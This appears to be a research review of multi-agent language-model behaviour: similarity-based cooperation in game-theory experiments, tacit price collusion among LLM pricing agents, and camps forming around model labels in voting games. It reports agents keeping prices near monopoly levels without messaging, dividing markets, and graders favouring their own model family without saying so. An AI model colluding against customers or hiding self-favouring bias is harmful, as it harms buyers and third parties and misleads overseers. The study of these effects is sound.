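Two players are similar enough for cooperation to last if, when one defects outright, the other defects too with probability at least 1/2. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3. A player who defects gets 1 if the other also defects and 5 otherwise. If the other defects with probability b, the average payoff from defecting is 5 − 4b, which is no better than 3 once b is at least 1/2.

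But a player can also switch to defecting only some of the time. Kundu and colleagues' definition allows this, because s′ can be any set of probabilities over the actions. A similar player then copies the probabilities but makes its own draw. If I start defecting with probability ε, my gain is

ε(2 − 3b) − bε²

For small ε, only the first term matters. I gain 2 when only I defect, which happens with probability about ε, and lose 3 when only the other player defects, which happens with probability about bε. Both of us defecting is too rare to make much difference. Defecting occasionally therefore raises my average payoff whenever b is below 2/3, so under the paper's definition the threshold for full cooperation is 2/3, not 1/2. At b = 0.6, for example, always defecting would lower my average payoff from 3 to 2.6, but defecting one time in six would raise it to about 3.02.

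When b is between 1/4 and 2/3, agents with these payoffs still cooperate some of the time. The equilibrium probability of cooperating is (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is two times in three at b = 1/2. Kundu and colleagues' experiments instead use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, the ε² term disappears, both calculations give a threshold of 1/2, and the equilibrium jumps from no cooperation to full cooperation at that threshold.

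They also prove a guarantee for larger groups. Let R be the gap between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. In any similarity equilibrium among n players, each player gets at least what the best common strategy would give, minus

R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

The term bⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that all the other agents would follow a switch. At b = 0.95, the possible loss is 5% of R with two agents but about 37% with ten.

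This is a worst case, and cooperation may survive when the guarantee is weak. Kundu and colleagues also analyse a public goods game, in which each player can put one unit into a common pot that is multiplied and shared equally. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, full contribution is the only equilibrium when b exceeds 0.5. Their formula raises that threshold to only about 0.63 for ten players.

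The guarantee also assumes that the other players follow independently. This assumption seems too pessimistic for a population built on one model. If copies all switch together or not at all, the chance that everyone follows is b, and the possible loss stays at 5% of R however large the group is.

Some games have no similarity equilibrium for intermediate values of b. The theory also assumes some evidential reasoning, so a strict causal reasoner would reject it. Kundu and colleagues offer it mainly as a testable description of how language models behave.

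### What models do with a similarity score

In the basic experiment, researchers told a model that another agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, that both were trying to maximise their own points, and that the other agent had the same information. They made up the similarity score, which ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Nine models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten samples for each decision.

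Six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell back to zero as the score approached 100%. The older GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout. With only ten samples, a figure like 70% could easily be off by 15 points, but the differences between always and never cooperating are clear.

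At 100% similarity, a population of DeepSeek agents would cooperate completely and a population of Claude Haiku agents would not cooperate at all. Someone who ran the game on only one model could therefore have reached either conclusion about AI agents in general, depending on the model.

The models' written reasoning helps to explain the split. Claude Haiku's reasoning at 100% was that defection is the dominant choice, an identical reasoner would notice this too, and both would therefore defect. The cooperating models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated which choice paid more. Both arguments start from the players' similarity. The cooperators mostly wrote about maximising their own points and hardly mentioned the total for both players, so they were not cooperating out of generosity.

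Changing the payoffs gave more support to the theory. Increasing the benefit of cooperation lowered the predicted threshold to 20% and then 10%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation at scores of 10% to 30%. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at 50%, as predicted. But the ε² term is zero in all these games, so the results can't show whether models take partial defection into account. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 would be a good test, because the two calculations then give different answers.

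Wording affected cooperation more than the theory predicts. When the prompt described how different the agents were ("30% different") instead of how similar they were ("70% similar"), Gemma cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude Haiku defected at every level.

Similarity was also less effective in groups. In the three-player public goods game, the theory predicts full contribution above a similarity score of 50%. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting at a score of 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed.

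Both mechanisms operate in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The models usually swerved about 90% of the time, and generally more often when given a similarity score. But when the score was 0%, Gemini went straight 30% of the time and Gemma always did, on the reasoning that a completely different driver would swerve. Both drivers see the same score, so two copies of Gemma given a score of 0% would crash every time.

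### Does the similarity have to be real?

Kundu and colleagues then told the models that the score came from a particular test, such as a personality questionnaire, a set of moral dilemmas or a difficult academic exam. This hardly changed the results, except that Claude Haiku now cooperated at most scores from 60% up. For comparison, two of the "tests" were coin tosses and die rolls made by an outside process, so the score had nothing to do with either agent. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to these scores much as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated them as noise, but when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

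So some of this cooperation is a response to the word "similar". Kundu and colleagues cite a comparable finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. But responding this way makes agents easy to exploit, since anyone who can fake a high similarity score can get them to cooperate and then defect against them.

When the scores were calculated from the models' actual answers, the outcome depended heavily on the choice of test. The same five models played the same game against one another each time. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, they achieved about 72% of the gain available from full cooperation. With scores based on the academic exam, they nearly always defected because their answers differed so much.

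In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models to separate the effect of making similar choices from the effect of being the same model. They found that a model cooperates as much with a stranger whose choices match its own as with another copy of itself. Cooperation depends on the expected match between decisions. The same instruction to be "rational" made some model families more cooperative and others less so, so including it in a shared prompt could have opposite effects on populations built on different models.

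In many ordinary simulations, nobody tells the agents what model the others run on, so they have no similarity score to reason about. This limits how much reasoning about copies can explain their behavior, though shared dispositions still affect them.

Agents might still work out the similarity for themselves. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that plan ahead in simple social dilemmas consistently settle into stable cooperation. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents could see either their past interactions with the partner or how both had played against the same third parties. The explanation for their cooperation builds on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an earlier theory in which an agent is uncertain about its own future choices and predicts them along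 with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence about a partner that has behaved similarly so far.

A record of past play shows whether a partner has cooperated as well as how similar it is, so a model might simply be reciprocating. To rule this out, Kundu and colleagues gave their agents only a number indicating similarity. Their design isolates the effect of similarity better, but Meulemans and colleagues' design is closer to what happens in a long-running simulated society. An earlier paper, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), conjectured that agents could also cooperate after learning that they had been trained in similar ways. Sharing a base model would be an extreme case of similar training.

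### Cooperation at other people's expense

Whether these effects are good depends on who else they affect. One of Kundu and colleagues' games can be read as a market in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Ordinary competitors undercut each other until both charge 2. When similarity is above 2/3, the only similarity equilibrium is for both to charge 5.

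In the theory this counts as full cooperation, and it maximises "welfare" because only the two sellers are players. For their customers it is collusion, with a collusion index of 1, even though the sellers exchange no messages. Gemini chose high prices when similarity scores were high, much as it had cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts described abstract actions and points, so a model might behave differently if told it was overcharging someone. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and recommend safeguards wherever agents receive similarity scores.

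Sharing a model probably makes some kinds of collusion easier than others. Two copies can settle on the same high price by doing what they would both do anyway. To divide up customers or take turns winning auctions, they have to act differently, which requires a label, a message or a shared random draw.

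## Do pricing agents collude more when all run on one model?

Experiments only partly support the idea that markets run entirely on one model are especially prone to collusion because copies of a model might tend to settle on the same price. Only some models keep prices near the monopoly level when they face their own copies. In the largest experiment, the market with the highest profits combined two different models.

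### The competitive price and the monopoly price

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement or communicating. In the standard theory, each seller could gain in the short term by undercutting the others, but doesn't because it expects them to cut their prices too.

Most of the pricing experiments use the same formula for customers' choices, known as logit demand. With four sellers, the share of customers who buy from seller i at price pᵢ is

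qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^((2 − p)/0.25) over all four sellers)

The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the seller's profit is (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates the two benchmarks for this market. At the Nash equilibrium, all four sellers charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. If they maximised their joint profit, as a monopolist owning all four would, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. Each seller has a strong incentive to cheat, because one that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34 and leaves each of them with 0.08.

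On the collusion index, a profit of 0.08 counts as 0 and a profit of 0.20 as 1. The index can mislead when prices are so high that customers stop buying. If all four sellers charge 3.00, each earns only about 0.03 and the index is about −0.4, even though the price is far higher than a cartel would charge. A low index therefore indicates competition only if prices are also low.

### Two sellers with the same algorithm

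Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed that simple learning programs can collude in a market like this one. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries prices and keeps a table of how profitable each has been in each situation. After long training, two copies held prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it for several periods before both returned to the high price.

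Language models don't need the training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods and told each to maximise its long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and their own notes, but the prompts did not mention collusion or that the rival was a computer. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested. The prompt that stressed profit led to profits close to the monopoly level. The other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units, and it led to an average profit equivalent to an index of about 0.55.

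Avoiding price wars partly explains the high prices. Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an early period, with one agent's plans replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had before. The behaviour has also persisted since GPT-4. In February 2026, two GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, for an index of 0.43.

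These experiments show that copies of a model can collude, but not that they collude more than different models would. Testing that requires running the same market with agents built on different models.

### Four models in eleven combinations

Lee did this with four sellers and four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. There were eleven compositions: four with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each ran 20 times for 200 periods. The agents saw the last 20 periods and their own short notes, and could not exchange messages. Lee measured the results over the last 50 periods and counted a market as settled if prices changed in at most five of them.

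| Sellers | Collusion index | Average of the one-model indices | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
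| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

The one-model markets differed so much that a study using only one of these models could have reached a very different conclusion depending on which it chose. Claude markets usually settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods, and 17 of the 20 ended near monopoly profit. Most Gemini markets also ended near monopoly profit, but in four of them the price stayed well above the monopoly level. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after the agents repeatedly undercut each other by one cent, while the other half settled higher. The GPT markets had the lowest index and the highest average price, because prices in 14 of the 20 drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where few customers buy.

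Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 colluded more than copies of any other model. This is surprising because Claude always defected in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiments when the prompt described the other player as 100% similar. That game was played once, while this one repeats for 200 periods. Lee's prompt also gave no information about the models behind the other sellers, so reasoning about similarity probably played little part.

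Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in one-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The effect varied widely between combinations, in both directions. Gemini and Claude together earned more than either did with its own copies, and adding Gemini to DeepSeek raised profits well above the average of their one-model results. Claude did worse with DeepSeek or GPT than expected from the one-model results. The market with one seller on each model ended close to competition in 10 of its 20 runs.

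Customers did better in mixed markets than in one-model markets, even though sellers' profits were about the same in both. In all seven mixed markets, the average price was lower than the average for the same models on their own, although for Gemini with Claude the gap was only two cents. Across all runs, the average price was 2.08 in one-model markets and 1.72 in mixed ones. Much of this difference comes from GPT's extreme prices. Without the markets that include GPT, the averages are 1.90 in one-model markets and 1.82 in mixed ones.

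Pairing a model that charges more than the monopoly price with one that charges less can raise profits without making either model more inclined to collude, because profit peaks at the monopoly price and falls on either side of it. If one market charges 1.51 and another charges 2.29, their profit indices are about 0.35 and 0.82, but a market that settled halfway, at 1.90, would have an index of 0.93. This effect could explain much of the gain from pairing Gemini with DeepSeek.

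The evidence for any single mixture is also fairly weak. For each one, Lee shuffled the runs between the mixed market and the matching one-model markets 20,000 times and counted how often chance gave a difference as large as the real one. Three mixtures passed the usual 5% threshold: Gemini with Claude, Gemini with DeepSeek, and the four-way mixture. But with seven mixtures, a low p-value can easily occur by chance, and none of the three passes after a correction for this. In a test that compares the runs by rank, the four-way mixture just passes after correction (p = 0.049), and by the same calculation Gemini with Claude would pass too. The result for Gemini with GPT is too inconsistent to rely on, since mixing lowered the index in the first ten runs and raised it in the next ten.

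### How a market settles on its price

All 220 Gemini sellers in the experiment opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, even though the models sampled with the usual amount of randomness. DeepSeek's opening prices averaged 2.74 and GPT's 1.87, both with a wide spread. Four Gemini sellers, or four Claude sellers, therefore start at the same price before they have any history to go on, just as copies of a model all name Toyota, although here the agreement has financial value.

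Prices then usually fell, since 3.00 and 2.50 are both above the monopoly price. Gemini changed its price in half of periods 2 to 30, and DeepSeek in about three quarters. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini and Claude each lowered their price in the next period a little over half the time, and DeepSeek did so 63% of the time.

After about period 30, Gemini and Claude sellers rarely changed their prices, so the market tended to stay at whatever price it had reached by then. From that point, Gemini sellers changed their prices in only 8% of periods and Claude sellers in 3%, and about a third of Gemini sellers and two fifths of Claude sellers never changed their price again. When a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own price in the next period only about one time in five.

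This differs from textbook tacit collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers seldom punished a price cut straight away, and prices stayed high mainly because few sellers tried to undercut. The average Gemini seller faced only about two new undercuts in the last 170 periods. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4 agents tended to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices for several periods. So two markets with the same collusion index can differ in how easily a determined price-cutter could end the high prices.

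Lee argues that Gemini raises prices in mixed markets because it opens with the highest price and also stops cutting at a higher price than the other models. The stopping price seems to matter more. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, but all-DeepSeek markets ended 40 cents lower than all-Claude markets because DeepSeek kept cutting. Lee never varied the opening prices, so their effect remains a guess. Forcing Gemini to open at 2.50 in some runs and 3.00 in others would test it.

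GPT behaved differently from the other three. Its notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices and adjust if the gap grew too large. If all four sellers follow such a rule, nothing keeps the market at any particular price. When one seller changes its price, the others follow, and these small changes add up to a large shift over time.

Only 11 of the 100 runs with at least one GPT seller settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without. Gemini settled in 19 of 20 runs with its own copies but in only one of 20 when GPT ran two of the four sellers, because the two models kept reacting to each other's changes. Without GPT, mixed markets settled about as often as one-model markets (50 of 60 runs versus 52 of 60).

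### The seller that holds the price up earns less

In a mixed market, the models do not earn equal profits. When Gemini and DeepSeek sold in the same market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Under the demand formula, a seller that charges six cents less sells about 27% more, so its profit is about 18% higher even though it earns 79 cents per unit instead of 85. Measured separately, DeepSeek's sellers had an index of 0.87 and Gemini's 0.59.

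Economists call this pattern price leadership. One firm keeps the price high, and the others price just below it and take some of its customers. The leader makes the high price possible but earns less than its followers. Lee found that when the models were paired, DeepSeek earned more than each of the other three, Claude earned more than Gemini and GPT, and Gemini earned more than GPT. The order was the same in the four-way market, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

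Under the demand formula, a slightly cheaper seller earns more, which explains DeepSeek's lead over Gemini. Gemini could have closed the gap by cutting its price six cents, but it rarely reacted once prices had settled, so DeepSeek kept its advantage for the rest of the run. GPT earned little for a different reason. Its average price was often close to its partner's, but it tended to charge more than its partner just after the partner had cut its price and less just after the partner had raised it.

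Sellers on the same model can also become leader and follower if their prompts differ. When Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent the prompt that stressed profit and the other the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the first agent charged more than the second and earned less. It also charged less than it did against an agent with its own prompt.

Lee's ranking of models will probably not last. All four were the cheapest models their developers offered, and Lee turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum. GPT-5 nano's aimless drift seems a poor guide to GPT-5.2, which reached a moderate index in a two-seller market with its reasoning set to high. The experiment also used only one prompt and one kind of market. It had no markets with three sellers on one model and one on another, so it can't show whether a single Gemini seller could keep prices high.

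### One model, different goals or information

Sellers that share a base model may still have different instructions and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, explain why this should matter. Let C be a seller's profit per period at the collusive price, D its profit in a period when it undercuts, and N its profit under competition. Suppose a price cut ends the cooperation for good. A seller that values next period's profit at δ times today's will hold the high price only if

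δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

In Lee's market (D = 0.34, C = 0.20 and N = 0.08), δ has to be at least 0.54. Every seller must be that patient, because a single impatient seller will cut its price and end the cooperation.

Data matters because a seller can't punish a cut it doesn't notice. If the rival detects a cut with probability ρ, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ(C − N))

With the same profits, the required patience rises to 0.70 when the rival notices half of all price cuts, and to 0.92 when it notices one in ten. Neither formula includes the base model. Two copies of a model may have the same disposition, but if one has been told to care only about today, or can't see the other's prices, they don't have the same reasons to keep prices high.

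Keppo and colleagues tested these ideas with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The prompts gave patient agents a δ of 0.95 and "myopic" agents a δ of 0. Each market ran ten times. Each run lasted up to 1,000 periods but stopped early if prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 consecutive periods. The last column of the table gives a collusion index calculated from the average price, assuming all sellers charged that price.

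| Sellers | Average price | Rise over the two-seller competitive price | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.90 |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 0% | 0.00 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| One sees rival prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| One large model, one small | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 1.00 |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 0.57 |
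| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 0.36 |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience and data weaken collusion. Their results show that an impatient seller lowers prices, but not that the difference between sellers has an effect of its own. Two patient agents charged 1.80 and two impatient ones charged 1.47. A mixed pair, with one of each, charged 1.62, close to the 1.64 average of those two prices. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, the mixed pair charged 2.00, well above the 1.68 average for the two equal pairs.

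The result for data is harder to interpret, because there was no market in which neither seller could see the other's prices. Prices might have been just as low there, which would mean they were low because of having less data rather than unequal data. One run does fit the theory, though. The seller without data stayed at 1.60 when its rival tried charging more. The rival then gave up, moved to 1.55 and took some of that seller's customers.

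More sellers made collusion slower and less complete, but the reported percentages make the decline look larger than it was. Keppo and colleagues compared every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower with more sellers. Lee calculated 1.33 for four, and the same formula gives about 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five. Measured against these, prices were 46% above the competitive level with three sellers, 23% with four and 15% with five, whose prices never settled. Three patient agents charged exactly the monopoly price for their market, 2.00, though they might have picked it only because it is a round number.

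Only one of these markets varied the base model. It paired the 32-billion-parameter version with a 14-billion-parameter one. Prices were almost as high as between two 32-billion-parameter models but took more than twice as long to settle. Both versions come from the same developer and inherit their behaviour from the same larger model, so this market tested only a narrow kind of mixture.

Keppo and colleagues call the large model the leader because it settled on a stable price early and the small one gradually came to follow it. In the run they describe in detail, the large model ended at about 1.75 and the small one at about 1.80, so the leader was the cheaper seller and would have earned more. Lee uses "leader" in a different sense, and the leader in that experiment was the more expensive seller and earned less.

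### How the software presents the market

Pairs of sellers running on the same model, with similar goals, can reach very different prices depending on the software around the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. When two agents each saw a full record of past prices, including their rival's, and named one price every period, they kept prices well above the competitive level. In another set-up, each agent saw a summary of its results and, every 25 periods, gave a set of probabilities from which ordinary software drew the prices. With two of these agents, prices drifted down towards the competitive level.

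Bichler and colleagues suggest that a full price record helps agents see and keep a high-price convention, whereas when agents see only summaries, a failed attempt at a high price just looks like a bad result, so they shift towards lower prices. When they paired an agent that saw the full record with one that saw summaries and could not see its rival's prices, the first often set a high price and the second learned to stay just below it. Here, a difference in software produced the leader-and-follower pattern again.

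In the same study, an algorithm called UCB colluded with its own copy but hardly at all with most other algorithms. UCB is a standard learning rule, not a language model, and it tries whichever option still looks most promising. Two copies of UCB stayed close to the highest allowed price even after ten million periods, but against five of the six other algorithms, UCB ended up near the competitive price. This is probably because UCB makes no random choices, so two copies that begin alike tend to change their prices together, and each finds that high prices are profitable because its rival charges them at the same time. Language models choose with some randomness and read about their rival's prices, so there is less reason to expect this from them.

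### Splitting a market between two models

Sellers can also collude by dividing up the products. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two firms that could each make two goods in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. The design follows *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply and the firms soon specialised without exchanging messages.

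Copies of a model can divide a market only if something distinguishes them. Here each firm can use the difference in costs to decide which good to choose, much as the labels Leader and Follower helped copies divide up targets.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how far each firm concentrates on one good, and how far one firm dominates each good, compared with the Nash equilibrium. These are the average scores when nothing restrained the firms, with 15 runs for each pair:

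| Pair | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

The same-model pairs average 2.98 and the mixed pairs 3.22. Individual runs varied enough that this difference could easily be chance. The margin of error runs roughly from mixed pairs scoring 0.2 lower to 0.7 higher, so mixing models is unlikely to reduce collusion much in this market. By comparison, automatic warnings, fines and suspensions lowered the average score across all six pairs from 3.10 to 1.82.

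The score measures specialisation rather than profit, so it isn't directly comparable with Lee's index. Two firms could specialise heavily and still produce too much to earn monopoly profits. A model that tends to concentrate on its cheaper product would also score high, even if it didn't respond to its rival.

### Which claims hold across the three studies?

Sellers don't need to share a model to collude. Gemini and Claude had the highest profits in Lee's experiment. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, large and small models together kept prices almost as high as two large models did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixed pairs divided the market at least as much as same-model pairs. These results don't support relying on different brands of model to keep prices down.

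Sharing a model also doesn't guarantee collusion. Copies of DeepSeek often competed in Lee's market, and two myopic copies of one model charged the competitive price in Keppo and colleagues' market. In the quantity game, however, all three models colluded strongly with their own copies.

The claim that collusion falls as the number of models rises is based almost entirely on Lee's four-model market. That market included DeepSeek, which keeps cutting prices, and GPT, which keeps prices moving, so its low prices may be due more to those two models than to the number of models. Four different models that all behaved like Claude might well have settled near the monopoly price. Separating the two explanations would require several four-model markets with different line-ups, and neither of the other studies had more than two models in a market.

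The pricing results better support a more modest claim, that a seller inclined to cut prices lowers prices and profits across the market, whether the inclination comes from its model, as with DeepSeek in Claude's market, or from its instructions, as with the myopic agents. There are exceptions even to this. When DeepSeek shared a market with Gemini, the price was lower than in an all-Gemini market, but the sellers' average profit was about the same. DeepSeek's own index was 0.87 there, higher than Gemini's and far above the 0.24 it reached with its own copies. A model's behavior with its own copies is therefore a poor guide to its behavior with other models.

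## Do agents side with others built on the same model?

Agents in a society can choose whom to vote for, write to and support, whereas a seller in a market can't choose its rivals. If the agents run on different models, they might form one camp per model. This could happen for three reasons. Agents built on the same model may prefer the same proposals, and so vote together without any loyalty to one another. They may find text in their own model's style more convincing. Or an agent may side with another because it sees that they share a model name.

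Research on models as graders gives some reason to think that both writing style and names could lead agents to favour others built on the same model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that models grading answers can favour their own. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers from their own model family, even after researchers used expert ratings to allow for differences in quality. Labels showing who wrote an answer can strengthen the bias, and models often don't mention it in their written reasoning.

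Two changes to a simulation can help separate these causes. Hiding the model names removes the label but leaves judgement and style unchanged. Giving agents false model names creates a mismatch between the label and the real model, which still shapes their judgement and style.

### Elections with true, false and missing labels

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) made both changes in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They built groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents from three, four and five families of open-weight models (which anyone can download), including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Some groups had equal numbers from each family, such as 3:3:3, and others had one larger family, such as 4:3:2. They ran each configuration 50 times.

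Every round, each agent casts a vote and sends it with a short message to two agents of its choice, who read it in the next round. In Leader Election, the group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote on which of them to remove. Removing an agent takes about two thirds of the votes, and the group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family in time. The researchers call these games "no-stakes" because all the agents succeed or fail together. No agent gains anything by supporting its own family or loses anything by being removed.

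In unlabelled runs, the agents were identified only by names such as "agent_0" and "agent_1". In labelled runs, each agent's prompt stated that agent's model family and listed the others in the form "agent_0 (Qwen)". In mislabelled runs, the researchers shuffled the family names so that every agent had a false one. They also repeated the labelled and mislabelled runs with colours, such as teal and coral, instead of family names.

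### How to tell whether a group has split

Homophily is a tendency to interact or agree more with agents that carry the same label. Factionalism is stronger, with the group's interactions splitting into communities that match the labels. Homophily can occur without factionalism, for example if agents lean slightly towards their own label but nearly all end up supporting the same candidate.

Del Giudice and colleagues measure both with an agreement graph, a network with an arrow from each agent to every agent it has written to. The weight of the arrow from A to B is the share of A's messages to B in which the vote A sent matched B's next vote. If A wrote to B in four rounds and B's next vote matched in three of them, the weight is 0.75. The weight records agreement, whether or not A's message caused it.

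The researchers test for homophily by dividing the average weight between agents with the same label by the average weight between agents with different labels. A pair counts as zero if neither agent wrote to the other, so the ratio also rises when agents write mostly to their own side. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers reshuffle the labels 1,000 times after the run and recalculate the ratio each time.

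The test for factions uses a standard algorithm to sort the agents into communities by how often they agreed, without using the labels. It then compares the communities with the labels using adjusted mutual information, a score that is about 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly. An experiment counts as factional only if it passes two statistical tests on the ratio and two on this score.

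### The camps follow the label, even a false one

All 24 experiments with true or false family labels met this standard, and none of the 12 unlabelled ones did. The table gives the range of scores across group sizes:

| Labels shown | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True families | True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
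| Shuffled families | False labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

In the unlabelled runs, sharing a model was not enough to create camps in these games. Sharing a model could still matter, though, because true labels might work only by helping agents find others that think alike. Shuffling the labels tests this, since a Qwen agent labelled "Gemma" can side either with the other Qwen agents, whose judgement and style it shares, or with the agents labelled "Gemma", which run on a mixture of models. The communities mostly followed the false labels.

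They matched the true families well enough to count as factional in only two of the 12 mislabelled experiments, both with nine agents in a 4:3:2 split. If every agent in that split gets a false label, all the members of at least one family must get the same one, so the false labels partly reproduce the true families.

A shared model may still add a small effect when it matches the label. In Leader Election with nine agents in equal families, the score was 0.53 with true labels and 0.35 with false ones. Colours gave a similar gap, 0.43 when they matched the families and 0.28 when they didn't. In Exclusion the colours gave the opposite result, 0.82 when they matched and 0.95 when they didn't, so the evidence is mixed.

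Del Giudice and colleagues also tested style directly, by calculating the probability that each agent's model assigned to the other agents' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probabilities to messages from their own family, whatever labels the agents saw. This was also true in the unlabelled runs, where no camps formed, so a familiar style can't be what split the groups. But the probability that a model assigned to copying another agent's vote did depend on the visible label.

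The agents could hardly have known that the labels were false. When the researchers asked the models which family they belonged to without giving a label in the prompt, only 35% of answers were right. When the prompt included a false label, 78% of answers repeated it and 11% named the true family.

Colours also produced camps, so camps can form without any preference for Qwen or Gemma. *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (Papachristou and Yuan, 2024) had already reported something similar with older models. Each of 50 agents had a random hobby, favourite colour and location, and could form up to five links with others. On every model tested, agents linked to similar agents more often than chance would predict, and a shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby. The preference depends on the setting, though. In a simulated company network, agents tended to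 link to others unlike themselves, such as managers.

### What the camps cost

Labels made the groups slower and less successful. On average, labelled groups in Del Giudice and colleagues' two games took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text than unlabelled ones, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Those success rates leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which nearly always failed (8 of 100 unlabelled runs succeeded and no labelled ones did). Success fell only from 100% to 96% in Leader Election with nine agents, but from 83% to 50% in Exclusion with twelve.

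The voting rules help explain why labels do harm here. In a group of twelve with four equal families, a leader needs nine votes, the equivalent of three whole families, so camps that each back their own candidate block one another. Labels helped pairs of copies in the target-collecting task described earlier, where each agent had its own label and the two had to act differently. Here several agents share each label, and the whole group has to agree.

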